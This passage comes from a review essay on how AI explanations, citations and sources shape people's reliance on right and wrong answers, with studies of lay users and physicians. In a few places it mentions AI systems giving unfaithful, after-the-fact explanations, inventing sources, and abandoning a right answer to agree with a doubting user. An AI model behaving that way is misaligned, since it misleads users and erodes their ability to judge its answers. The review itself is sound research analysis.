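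| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 0.86 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 0.94 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 1.08 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 1.04 | 51.5% |

Explanations increased acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Sources raised acceptance of right answers by about 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, and the difference between those two effects was statistically significant. Adding an explanation to the sources undid much of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. The best average accuracy was only a little better than a coin toss because the questions were so misleading.

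Explanations also made people less inclined to look further. Without an explanation or sources, participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question about 71% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, both figures fell to about 28%.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a link, and people opened at least one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who left the links closed and 19.5% when there were no links. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be because those who clicked were more careful or had easier questions. Even after opening a link, people followed Theta's wrong answer in 63% of cases.

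Some participants drew conclusions from the links without opening them. Twenty-nine people said they had rejected an answer because it came without sources, and one called missing links a "red flag". In this experiment, links appeared equally often with right and wrong answers, so missing links didn't indicate an error. They may indicate one with a real chatbot, if it tends to omit sources when it can't find any.

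The sources were unusually good. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, an AI search engine, and found that they were real, relevant and mostly accurate. This was true even of the sources linked in wrong answers, so a reader who opened one could often find evidence against Theta's answer. If a chatbot invents its sources or cites pages that repeat its mistake, opening them may not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, or may make them worse at it.

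Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one of the three, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave the populations as 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there.

People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. The drop shows that many people noticed the contradictions, but most still accepted an answer that the explanation refuted. The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers didn't add the contradictions deliberately, so those questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

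A contradiction in an explanation is a useful warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the answer is right. A user who accepted every answer with a consistent explanation would have accepted all 12 right answers and nine of the 12 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.33. If developers train models to contradict themselves less without making them more accurate, users will lose this warning.

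### Telling people which answer is better

An explanation can help a great deal if it accurately labels the weaker answer. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) tested this with a system that writes answers from documents it retrieves. For each of 30 questions, people compared a better answer with a worse one and said which they trusted more. They then saw the same pair with explanations and chose again.

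The worse response covered only one aspect of the subject, or the model had written it without using documents. The explanations were always truthful about this. People read that a response written without documents "has no traceable origin" and that a narrow one might miss important points. The better response came with its supporting passages, links from individual statements to those passages, or a note that it covered several aspects.

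People chose the better response in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In 69 cases, they switched from the worse response to the better one. Links for individual statements produced 27 of these switches, lists of supporting passages 23, and notes about coverage 19. Even with truthful explanations, people did not choose the better response in the other 135 comparisons.

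Participants' comments suggest that they often preferred a response because it was clear, specific or practical, even if it was the weaker one. Some dismissed sources as irrelevant to subjective questions, such as which Marvel film is best. The comments are some evidence that clarity can lead people to trust an answer more than they should, but the researchers didn't test this by comparing clearer and less clear versions of the same response.

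These results show that accurate labels can change people's preferences, but not how well people would notice a problem the system didn't point out. A response without sources can also be correct, so the response people judged "better" was not necessarily the right answer. Only 21 people took part, and the six who completed every question supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

### What people learn from a wrong explanation

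Researchers were testing incorrect explanations before chatbots became common. The review in *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2019 experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues on trust in systems that identify offensive tweets, and Lakkaraju and Bastani's 2020 finding that incorrect explanations can affect people's trust in AI for criminal justice. In a 2024 study of bird identification, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations could mislead people who knew nothing about the subject.

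Explanations may not need real content to have an effect. Random highlighting raised people's scores at spotting fake hotel reviews almost as much as real highlighting did.

Spitzer and colleagues asked what people learn from incorrect explanations. Their 160 participants had to recognise Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian architecture. They read a description of the styles, then classified six photographs alone, 12 with or without help from GPT-4o, and finally six more alone.

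The AI always named the right style. It also gave one group a correct explanation and another group an incorrect one, which pointed to features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. A third group saw only the AI's answers, and a fourth had no help.

| Help during the main task | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for describing the styles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
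| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was helping them, people were less accurate with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = 0.021). Because the AI was never wrong, this accuracy only measures how often people followed its answers. The experiment therefore can't show whether correct explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. If a system's explanations are worse when its answers are wrong, it would be sensible to become more sceptical after a bad explanation.

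The drop was also small. People who read an explanation with the wrong features still gave the right answer 86% of the time, although they could open a description of the three styles whenever they liked. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people who saw only the answer.

Spitzer and colleagues' final test doesn't establish their claim that incorrect explanations damaged people's ability to do the task later, which they call a "misinformation effect". People who had read incorrect explanations scored 63.3%, compared with 72.5% for those who had read correct ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085). Those who had read incorrect explanations did about as well as people who had seen none. Spitzer and colleagues also report that the data did not support this hypothesis.

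The harm was clearer when participants described each style in their own words at the end. A language model scored these descriptions for correctness. People who had read incorrect explanations scored lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons). The difference between people who had read incorrect explanations and those who had read correct ones was again uncertain (p = 0.104).

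These participants may have learned to recognise the styles from the correct labels but learned the wrong reasons for those labels. They could then pass a test of familiar buildings but fail on an unusual one, or teach the wrong reasons to others. This danger is greater for a user who wants to learn from an AI than for one who needs a single answer.

### Can readers recognise a faithful explanation?

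None of these experiments compared faithful and unfaithful explanations of both right and wrong answers, so they can't show whether more faithful explanations would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They do suggest that readers wouldn't notice that the explanations were more faithful.

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI, R1, had reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations rated highest even though they had the least to do with R1's reasoning. DeepSeek V3 wrote them without knowing how R1 reached its answers, whereas R1 produced the traces on the way to its answers, although a trace may not be a full or accurate report of its reasoning.

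Palod and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Sharma and colleagues. When people saw language models' responses one at a time, they found those with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as those with genuine ones. Chatbot users normally see responses this way too.

### What the combined results hide

In their meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The experiments came from 74 papers and produced 370 measured effects, since many tested several conditions. Guo and colleagues mistakenly describe the 370 effects as 370 studies.

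The meta-analysis expresses effects in standard deviations so that it can combine tests with different scoring systems. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither result changed significantly when the AI gave explanations or its confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence, and more to the type of task and how people and AI divide the work.

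The average covers very different experiments. Almost all of the variation in the measured effects (97.7% for the comparison with the better of the person or the AI alone) came from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. A route drawn through a maze and a list of feature weights both count as explanations, although people can check only the route. Vaccaro and colleagues think explanations may work differently with different types of AI, but they had too few experiments to find out.

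Explanations can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so their effects can cancel out in an average. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with it. If an explanation made people follow the AI every time, their score would rise from 69% to 73% on the reviews and fall from 90% to 73% on the birds. Across many such tasks, the average effect could be close to zero even though the explanation had a strong effect on each.

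An explanation could also improve discernment by too little to detect, on a task where there was little to gain. Guo and colleagues argue that a null result is hard to interpret unless researchers have first worked out how much a perfect reader could gain from the information in each case. The meta-analysis records overall performance, so it also can't show whether people accepted more right answers, more wrong ones or both.

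Most of those experiments predate the wide use of chatbots. In *AutoAnalysis*, a follow-up limited to generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract their results, collecting 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers. The main pattern was similar. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 cases where the original researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI help did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

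This time, explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone (p = 0.002). Vaccaro and colleagues report no similar association with doing better than both the person and the AI. They caution that these comparisons are exploratory, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. They checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected mistakes.

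People with AI help also improved more over working alone where the AI was better than they were, so some may have gained simply by accepting more of its answers.

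## Do experts see through a bad explanation?

Most people in the experiments so far knew little about the task, so they had to judge an explanation by how it read. A doctor can also compare it with what she knows. If a system calls a mole dangerous because its border is uneven, she can check whether it is uneven and judge how much that matters. Studies suggest that this knowledge gives doctors partial protection. They reject many badly supported answers, but they often follow a wrong one when the evidence for it looks medically sound.

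### Lay people and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested both groups on photographs of skin. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at 12 photographs each and decided whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a short list of reasons written by a language model, GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with having no AI:

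| What came with the diagnosis | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written reasons did best overall only because the AI was usually right. They added 4.8 points to the benefit of a right diagnosis and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. If people responded the same way to a system with accuracy below about 58%, written reasons would do worse than a bare diagnosis.

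The written reasons rarely described features that weren't there. More often, they cited a recognised sign of melanoma that was only partly present or hard to see. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma and explained that one half didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign, and a lay person who looks for it in an irregular mole will probably find some.

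The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, a much harder task. They saw a photograph without any patient history and typed up to three possible diagnoses. The AI was right about 79% of the time. On their own, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and the AI raised this by about 21 percentage points. Wrong AI diagnoses had almost no effect on their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw.

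In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu on the difference between clinicians and lay people. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against her training, while a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion.

The physicians' results are weak evidence for this account. Each physician saw only two or three wrong AI diagnoses, and at 11.5% accuracy most would have misdiagnosed all of those images without the AI, so its mistakes couldn't have lowered their accuracy. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to another would also look unaffected. Even with help from an AI that was right four times in five, physicians put the correct diagnosis first only about a third of the time. People reluctant to follow an AI will avoid many of its mistakes without recognising them.

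A comparison with 320 medical students is more informative because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got answers right only when the AI did. Deferential participants were about 7 percentage points more common among students than physicians, and were also more common among people with less expertise in skin disease. But the label also covers someone who ignored the AI's wrong answer and then made a different mistake, so the gap partly reflects how much each group knew.

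Written reasons did not make the physicians more accurate than a bare diagnosis did. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and 25.8 points with a bare diagnosis, though DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that this difference was not statistically significant. Written reasons may have helped physicians judge their own answers, since the correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written reasons and 0.08 without AI. The 0.49 figure seems to come from only about 26 physicians, judging by its p-value, so the result needs to be replicated.

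The physicians' apparent resistance was also weaker when they saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. When the diagnosis came with written reasons, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher in this order, although average final accuracy was about the same in both orders.

### Explanations that expose an irrelevant cue

Doctors should have the best chance of catching an AI's mistake when a faithful explanation shows that it used something medically irrelevant. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomized study published in *JAMA*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians case descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, and asked how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Some of the AI's predictions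 came from deliberately biased models, such as one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps, which for the biased models marked parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. An unbiased model raised this by about 3 points without heat maps and 4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by about 11 points without heat maps and 9 points with them. The heat maps recovered about 2 of the 11 points, which could have been chance. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 points of further harm to 7 points of benefit. The study therefore doesn't rule out modest protection, but it does show that clinicians can look at a sign that a model is bad and still be misled by the model.

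A heat map may be a poor way to deliver the warning because it shows which part of the image influenced the model's answer but not which feature there mattered. A clinician who sees colour over a collarbone has to work out that the model may be responding to an elderly patient's thin bones. She could instead assume that the colouring is imprecise and that the model was using the lung beside it.

*Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for AI advice on chest X-rays. Each of 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI (Applied Radiology, *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*). *Local* explanations pointed to a specific area of the image. *Global* explanations described the system's general reasoning and showed similar images from earlier examinations (Health Imaging,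 *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*).

In figures published by RSNA, the radiological society behind the journal, physicians who received correct advice were right about 93% of the time with local explanations and 85% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were right about 24% and 26% of the time. Most of their final answers were therefore wrong when the AI's advice was wrong, even though they had the training to read the image themselves. Physicians also accepted or rejected the advice faster when it pointed to an area of the image, whether or not the advice was correct. The study compared two kinds of explanation, so these figures don't show how either compares with no explanation. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation affected physicians without their knowing it.

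Some explanations neither help nor hurt professionals much. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% when a heat map was added. The increase from adding the heat map was not statistically significant.

The format of a written explanation may matter more. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several explanation formats for doctors reading radiology cases. The trade-press summary *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. A list of possible diagnoses, a format familiar to doctors, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A familiar format may make an explanation look more professional without giving the doctor anything more to check.

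### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

A newer study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), looked at specialists who could read the evidence for themselves. It recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries, twenty of whom had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone and then saw the answer from CORA, a system that retrieves medical texts and cites them. The physicians judged whether each cited passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, and then kept or changed their own answers.

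Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. To see how well they used CORA's advice, Chanda and colleagues looked at the cases in which either the physician or CORA had started with the right answer, but not both:

| Did the physician think a citation supported CORA's answer? | CORA right, physician wrong: switched to CORA's answer | CORA wrong, physician right: kept own answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
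| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians almost always resisted CORA's mistakes when they saw no supporting citation, but they gave up their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when they thought a citation supported the wrong one. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can look like support without establishing the answer, and they argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none.

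The physicians' response was more reasonable than this makes it sound. In these 219 disagreements, CORA was right in 84% of the cases with a supporting citation and 67% of those without one. Perceived support was therefore a weak sign that CORA was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The physicians also made more mistakes by rejecting CORA's right answers (61) than by accepting its wrong ones (17). Someone who always sided with CORA in these cases would have been right 171 times, compared with the physicians' 141. These totals count every mistake equally, which a hospital might not want to do.

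The 35% and 92% come from only 48 decisions. Chanda and colleagues didn't control which citations looked supportive, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may have come from harder questions. A physician already persuaded by CORA's answer may also have judged its citations more generously, so her change of mind may partly explain why they seemed supportive.

### Trust and responsibility

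These studies fit the idea that experts use their knowledge to judge an explanation's content, and that this works best when something is visibly missing or wrong. Other influences can make them less likely to examine it closely. In an earlier experiment on melanoma, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024), clinicians' trust in a diagnosis they agreed with was only weakly correlated (0.087) with whether the AI's reasons matched their own. Giving shared reasons little weight makes sense, since they can reflect a shared mistake, but the result also suggests that most of the clinicians' trust came from something other than the AI's reasons.

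Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, studied how trust and a sense of responsibility affect reliance. Their 200 participants were members of the public, not professionals, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. They guessed whether each of 12 used cars cost more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with the chance to change their answer after seeing the AI's. The AI was right half of the time. About half of the participants also saw how much each feature of the car had influenced the AI's answer.

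After the 12 cars, participants rated how well they understood the AI's reasoning, how competent it was and how far it was responsible for the result. Matschak and colleagues then estimated how these ratings were related to *harmful switches*, in which someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. A positive number means more harmful switches:

| Route from perceived transparency to harmful switches | Estimated effect |
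| --- | --- |
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through greater trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
| Through assigning more responsibility to the AI | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

On this account, people who feel they understand the AI are better at resisting its mistakes. But they also trust it more and feel less responsible for the result, and these two effects together outweigh the first.

The experiment supports this less firmly than it may appear to, because Matschak and colleagues randomly assigned the explanations, but not how transparent people found the AI, how much they trusted it or whom they held responsible. Someone who had often followed the AI might have called it competent and responsible afterwards to justify doing so. The explanations also raised perceived transparency only slightly, so their estimated effect on harmful switches through these perceptions was about 0.03 (0.192 ×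 0.173).

Matschak and colleagues emphasise that the trust and responsibility routes were significant only for harmful switches. But the total association between transparency and helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, was 0.174, almost the same as for harmful switches. The simplest reading is that people who found the AI transparent followed it more often, whether it was right or wrong.

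Doctors may behave differently, since they remain professionally and often legally responsible for a diagnosis. That could make them check more carefully, but it could also tempt them to use an AI's agreement as a defence if something goes wrong. An experiment on car prices can't show which effect is stronger.

Lack of time is another likely obstacle, though none of these studies tested it by giving some doctors less time than others. If people check an explanation only when the effort seems worthwhile, as the maze experiments suggest, a doctor with a full waiting room will check less. Checking was unusually easy in Chanda and colleagues' study, where the relevant sentences were highlighted and physicians had to rate every citation before continuing.

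### How far written cases resemble medical practice

Doctors in a clinic have more ways to discover that an AI is wrong than the doctors in these studies had. They can examine the patient, ask about symptoms, order another test or call a colleague. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study had only a photograph, and Chanda and colleagues told theirs not to consult anyone or look anything up.

Doctors in practice may also be less alert than participants in a study, who know that researchers are examining their judgement and see several AI mistakes in half an hour. A doctor who has used a reliable system for a year may have stopped expecting mistakes. None of these experiments followed doctors long enough to show whether they check a system's answers less carefully over time or learn where it fails.

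The studies also don't directly measure how much better experts are than lay people at resisting the same bad explanation. Xu and colleagues gave lay people and physicians different tasks, and the other medical studies included no lay people.

### Medically sound explanations can still be unfaithful

Even a perfect knowledge of medicine wouldn't tell a doctor whether an explanation is faithful. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, one model made each diagnosis, and the researchers then gave GPT-4V the photograph and the diagnosis and asked it to explain the reason. GPT-4V had no information about how the first model had reached its answer, so its explanations were rationalizations even when the diagnosis was right and the signs they described were real.

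If a model cites a mole's uneven border to explain its answer, a dermatologist can check the border. If it is smooth, she knows the explanation is wrong about the mole. If it is uneven, she has some evidence about the patient, but she still doesn't know whether the model based its answer on the border or on surgical ink beside the mole.

Experts don't always agree on the medical question either. Xu and colleagues asked three dermatologists to rate how accurate and how informative the explanations were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.42 for accuracy and 0.37 for informativeness.

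*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a 2026 study of cancer scans, found a similar limit in interviews with users. One type of explanation let them check whether the AI had identified a real lesion, but not whether it had used sound logic to decide how far the cancer had spread.

Expertise protects doctors best when the explanation shows what the system actually used. If the system relied on a scanner mark and outlined it, a radiologist would reject the mark as evidence at once. But if the system relied on the mark and outlined a cloudy patch instead, her knowledge would only make the explanation more convincing. Someone with no medical training could expose the problem by covering the mark and running the system again.

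## What helps users rely on the right answers?

Users can make several other checks as simple as covering the scanner mark. But a check or a redesigned screen can reduce the number of wrong answers people accept just by making them suspicious of everything. Suppose a user accepts 80 of 100 right answers and 60 of 100 wrong ones, and a stern warning lowers these figures to 60 and 45. She now accepts 15 fewer wrong answers but also 20 fewer right ones, and an answer she accepts is no more likely to be right than before. If a measure lowered the figures to 78 and 40 instead, she would have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater strictness alone helps only if she had been accepting answers that fell below her reliance threshold.

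### Checks that users can make themselves

A user who *decides before seeing the AI's answer* can check that answer against her own separate judgement. This takes the time the AI was supposed to save, and it is little use on a question she can't begin to answer. It can also make her stubborn. In the Eurovision experiment, people who had judged first rarely switched to the AI's answer. With a chatbot, she has to keep her answer to herself, or the chatbot may just repeat it.

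Users can often save time by checking one claim that would probably be false if the answer were wrong. Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that she doesn't need a visa. It gives three reasons: the country depends on tourism, it has recently simplified its rules, and its foreign ministry lists her nationality as exempt. The third is the most useful to check, because it would probably be false if she needed a visa. The first two could easily be true either way, so she would learn almost nothing from checking them.

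Suppose a claim like the third one holds up for 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the chatbot is right 80% of the time on such questions. Finding her nationality on the ministry's list then raises the probability that she needs no visa from 80% to 95%, and not finding it lowers the probability to 20%. Confirming a claim that holds up for 98% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would raise the probability only to 81%. The check can mislead her if she opens a page that repeats the chatbot's mistake, or if the exemption covers tourists and she is going there to work.

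She could also *ask for the case against* the answer, which takes one message and the time to read the reply. This tests the answer against objections she can check. She can look up an objection such as "the exemption may not cover paid work", but "rules sometimes change" applies to every visa question and doesn't help her judge this answer. A chatbot can object to a right answer too, and in Palod and colleagues' experiment, arguments on both sides helped people only somewhat. The chatbot may also treat the request as a sign of doubt and abandon a right answer to agree with her. She should judge the objections themselves and ignore any change of answer that comes without a new fact.

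Another check is to change the factor presented as decisive in the explanation. Suppose a chatbot recommends flat A over flat B because of its shorter commute. The user can swap the two commutes and ask again in a new conversation. If the chatbot still recommends flat A, the commute probably wasn't decisive. If it now recommends flat B, the explanation has passed a test of faithfulness, but flat A may still have been the wrong choice because the chatbot may have given the commute far too much weight.

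A changed answer is therefore evidence about whether the explanation is faithful, not whether the answer is correct. It bears on correctness only when it shows that the AI relied on something the user knows is irrelevant, such as the scanner mark.

Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons why this kind of test can go wrong with language models. The same question can get different answers on different runs, and removing a comma can change the answer. A model may also answer from what it learned in training instead of the text it was given. For example, models can still classify a review as positive or negative after someone has removed every word that expresses an opinion. An unnatural edit may also cause a refusal. The user can guard against some of this by repeating the original question and by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the colour of the front door. If changing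 the colour also changes the recommendation, a change after swapping the commutes is only weak evidence that the commute mattered. A real reason can also fail the test when another reason is sufficient by itself. If flat A is cheaper as well as closer, the chatbot may recommend it whatever the commute.

*Visible Reasoning* (2026) describes a tool that ranks the sources behind a recommendation by their influence and lets the user exclude one and run the system again. The 50 people who tested it, all with a background in computing, answered a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down question about whether the ranking helped them understand and trust the recommendation. The test didn't measure whether the tool helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones.

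*Asking again and comparing* takes only seconds, but it mostly tests whether the chatbot is consistent. Suppose it repeats 95% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If an answer initially has an 80% probability of being right, getting the same answer again raises that only to 84%, while getting a different one lowers it to 40%. A contradiction is therefore much stronger evidence than a repeat. Asking a different company's chatbot gives somewhat more independent evidence.

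The user can also *consult the system's record on similar questions* to see how often it is right. This takes little effort if someone has already kept a record, but much more if she has to compile it herself. Separate figures for different kinds of question are more useful than one overall figure. If a system is right about 95% of common medicines and 60% of rare ones, she can accept its answers about common medicines and check those about rare ones. The figures can mislead her after the system is updated, or if her question only looks like the ones in the record.

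The wording of an AI's track record may affect how people use it. In medical-themed experiments described in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute told people what percentage of an AI's recommendations were wrong, presenting this as either the AI's accuracy or its risk of error. They report that warnings about risk made people less likely to take on the AI's biases. "Right 90% of the time" and "wrong 10% of the time" contain the same information, so the wording can make people more careful but can't help them identify which answers are wrong.

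### Making people think before they accept

Users may skip these checks, so designers have tried to build them in. A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

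*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test with AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. In the forcing designs, they first had to click a button, make their own decision or wait 30 seconds. The table shows how well participants identified the ingredient. The last row is an approximate calculation from the others and isn't in the paper.

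| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points and acceptance of right advice by about 5. People went from being about 1.1 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice to about 1.4 times as likely, so they became somewhat better at telling the two apart. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, and small losses on its right answers cancelled most of the gain on its wrong ones. People without AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong.

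The benefit is less clear for the whole decision, including the replacement. On that measure, people followed wrong advice 30% of the time when they saw it immediately and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues also found no clear difference between the three forcing designs. Participants found forcing more complex to use. Those who trusted the AI more or liked using it more also tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that picks the design users prefer could easily pick the worse one.

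Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

Giving people a full explanation seems to be more useful than making them complete a partial one. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. People accepted fewer wrong AI suggestions with partial explanations than with none, and fewer still with full ones. Both tasks let people check the suggestions, which is faster with the full solution. Forcing people to think helps less when a good explanation would have let them check the answer directly.

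### Changing the explanation when trust is too low or too high

Making people slow down on every question wastes time on answers they would have judged well anyway. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested intervening only when people's trust was likely to mislead them. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, made a final decision and learned the right answer. They then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

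The doctors' mistakes varied with how much they trusted the AI. When they disagreed with it, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, the AI gave a few sentences supporting its answer when trust was below 5, and one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Srinivasan and Thomason measured the result by adding the share of right answers people rejected to the share of wrong answers they accepted. This sum falls only when the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers widens, so it measures how well people tell the two apart. If people merely become more suspicious, the extra rejections of right answers offset the avoided mistakes.

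Showing users supporting explanations when their trust was low cut the sum of two error rates by 9–38%. These were how often users rejected right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. Showing counterarguments when trust was high cut the sum by 19–36%. In a further experiment, 60 people answered science questions with help from a real language model, Llama 3.1. When trust was very low or very high, the sum fell from 83.5% to 68.2%, so the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. Decisions were right 67.8% of the time instead of 58.4%.

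These results are among the more encouraging for explanations, though the groups had only 20 or 30 people each. The analysis also pooled decisions instead of averaging over people, so a few very distrustful participants could have supplied many of the low-trust cases. When trust was high, some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, since a ten-second pause without a counterargument also reduced mistakes. A message that the AI was "thinking" didn't help when trust was low.

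Showing the explanations every time was less effective. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made worse decisions than those who never saw them. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust also did worse if they always saw counterarguments than if they never saw them. This suggests that users of an ordinary chatbot would do better to ask for the case against an answer only when they feel most inclined to accept it.

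The full system would be hard for a company to build because it requires an estimate of how much each user trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how earlier problems had gone, but none of their methods scored above 0.5 out of 1 at detecting either low or high trust. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is right 99% of the time and its user 60%, nearly all of the counterarguments would target right answers.

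### Splitting the advice by source of evidence

A system that uses several kinds of evidence can show users the conclusion it draws from each. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from GPT-5.1. The model assessed each car three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate ones, which were meant to warn people to look more closely when they conflicted.

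The AI was right about 75% of the cars whether or not its two partial verdicts agreed, because the researchers had chosen the cars that way. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the advice was right, but people acted as if it were:

| Partial verdicts | What people saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Likelihood ratio of accepting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreed | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 62.5% | 1.13 |
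| Agreed | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 75.0% | 1.07 |
| Disagreed | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 53.8% | 1.28 |
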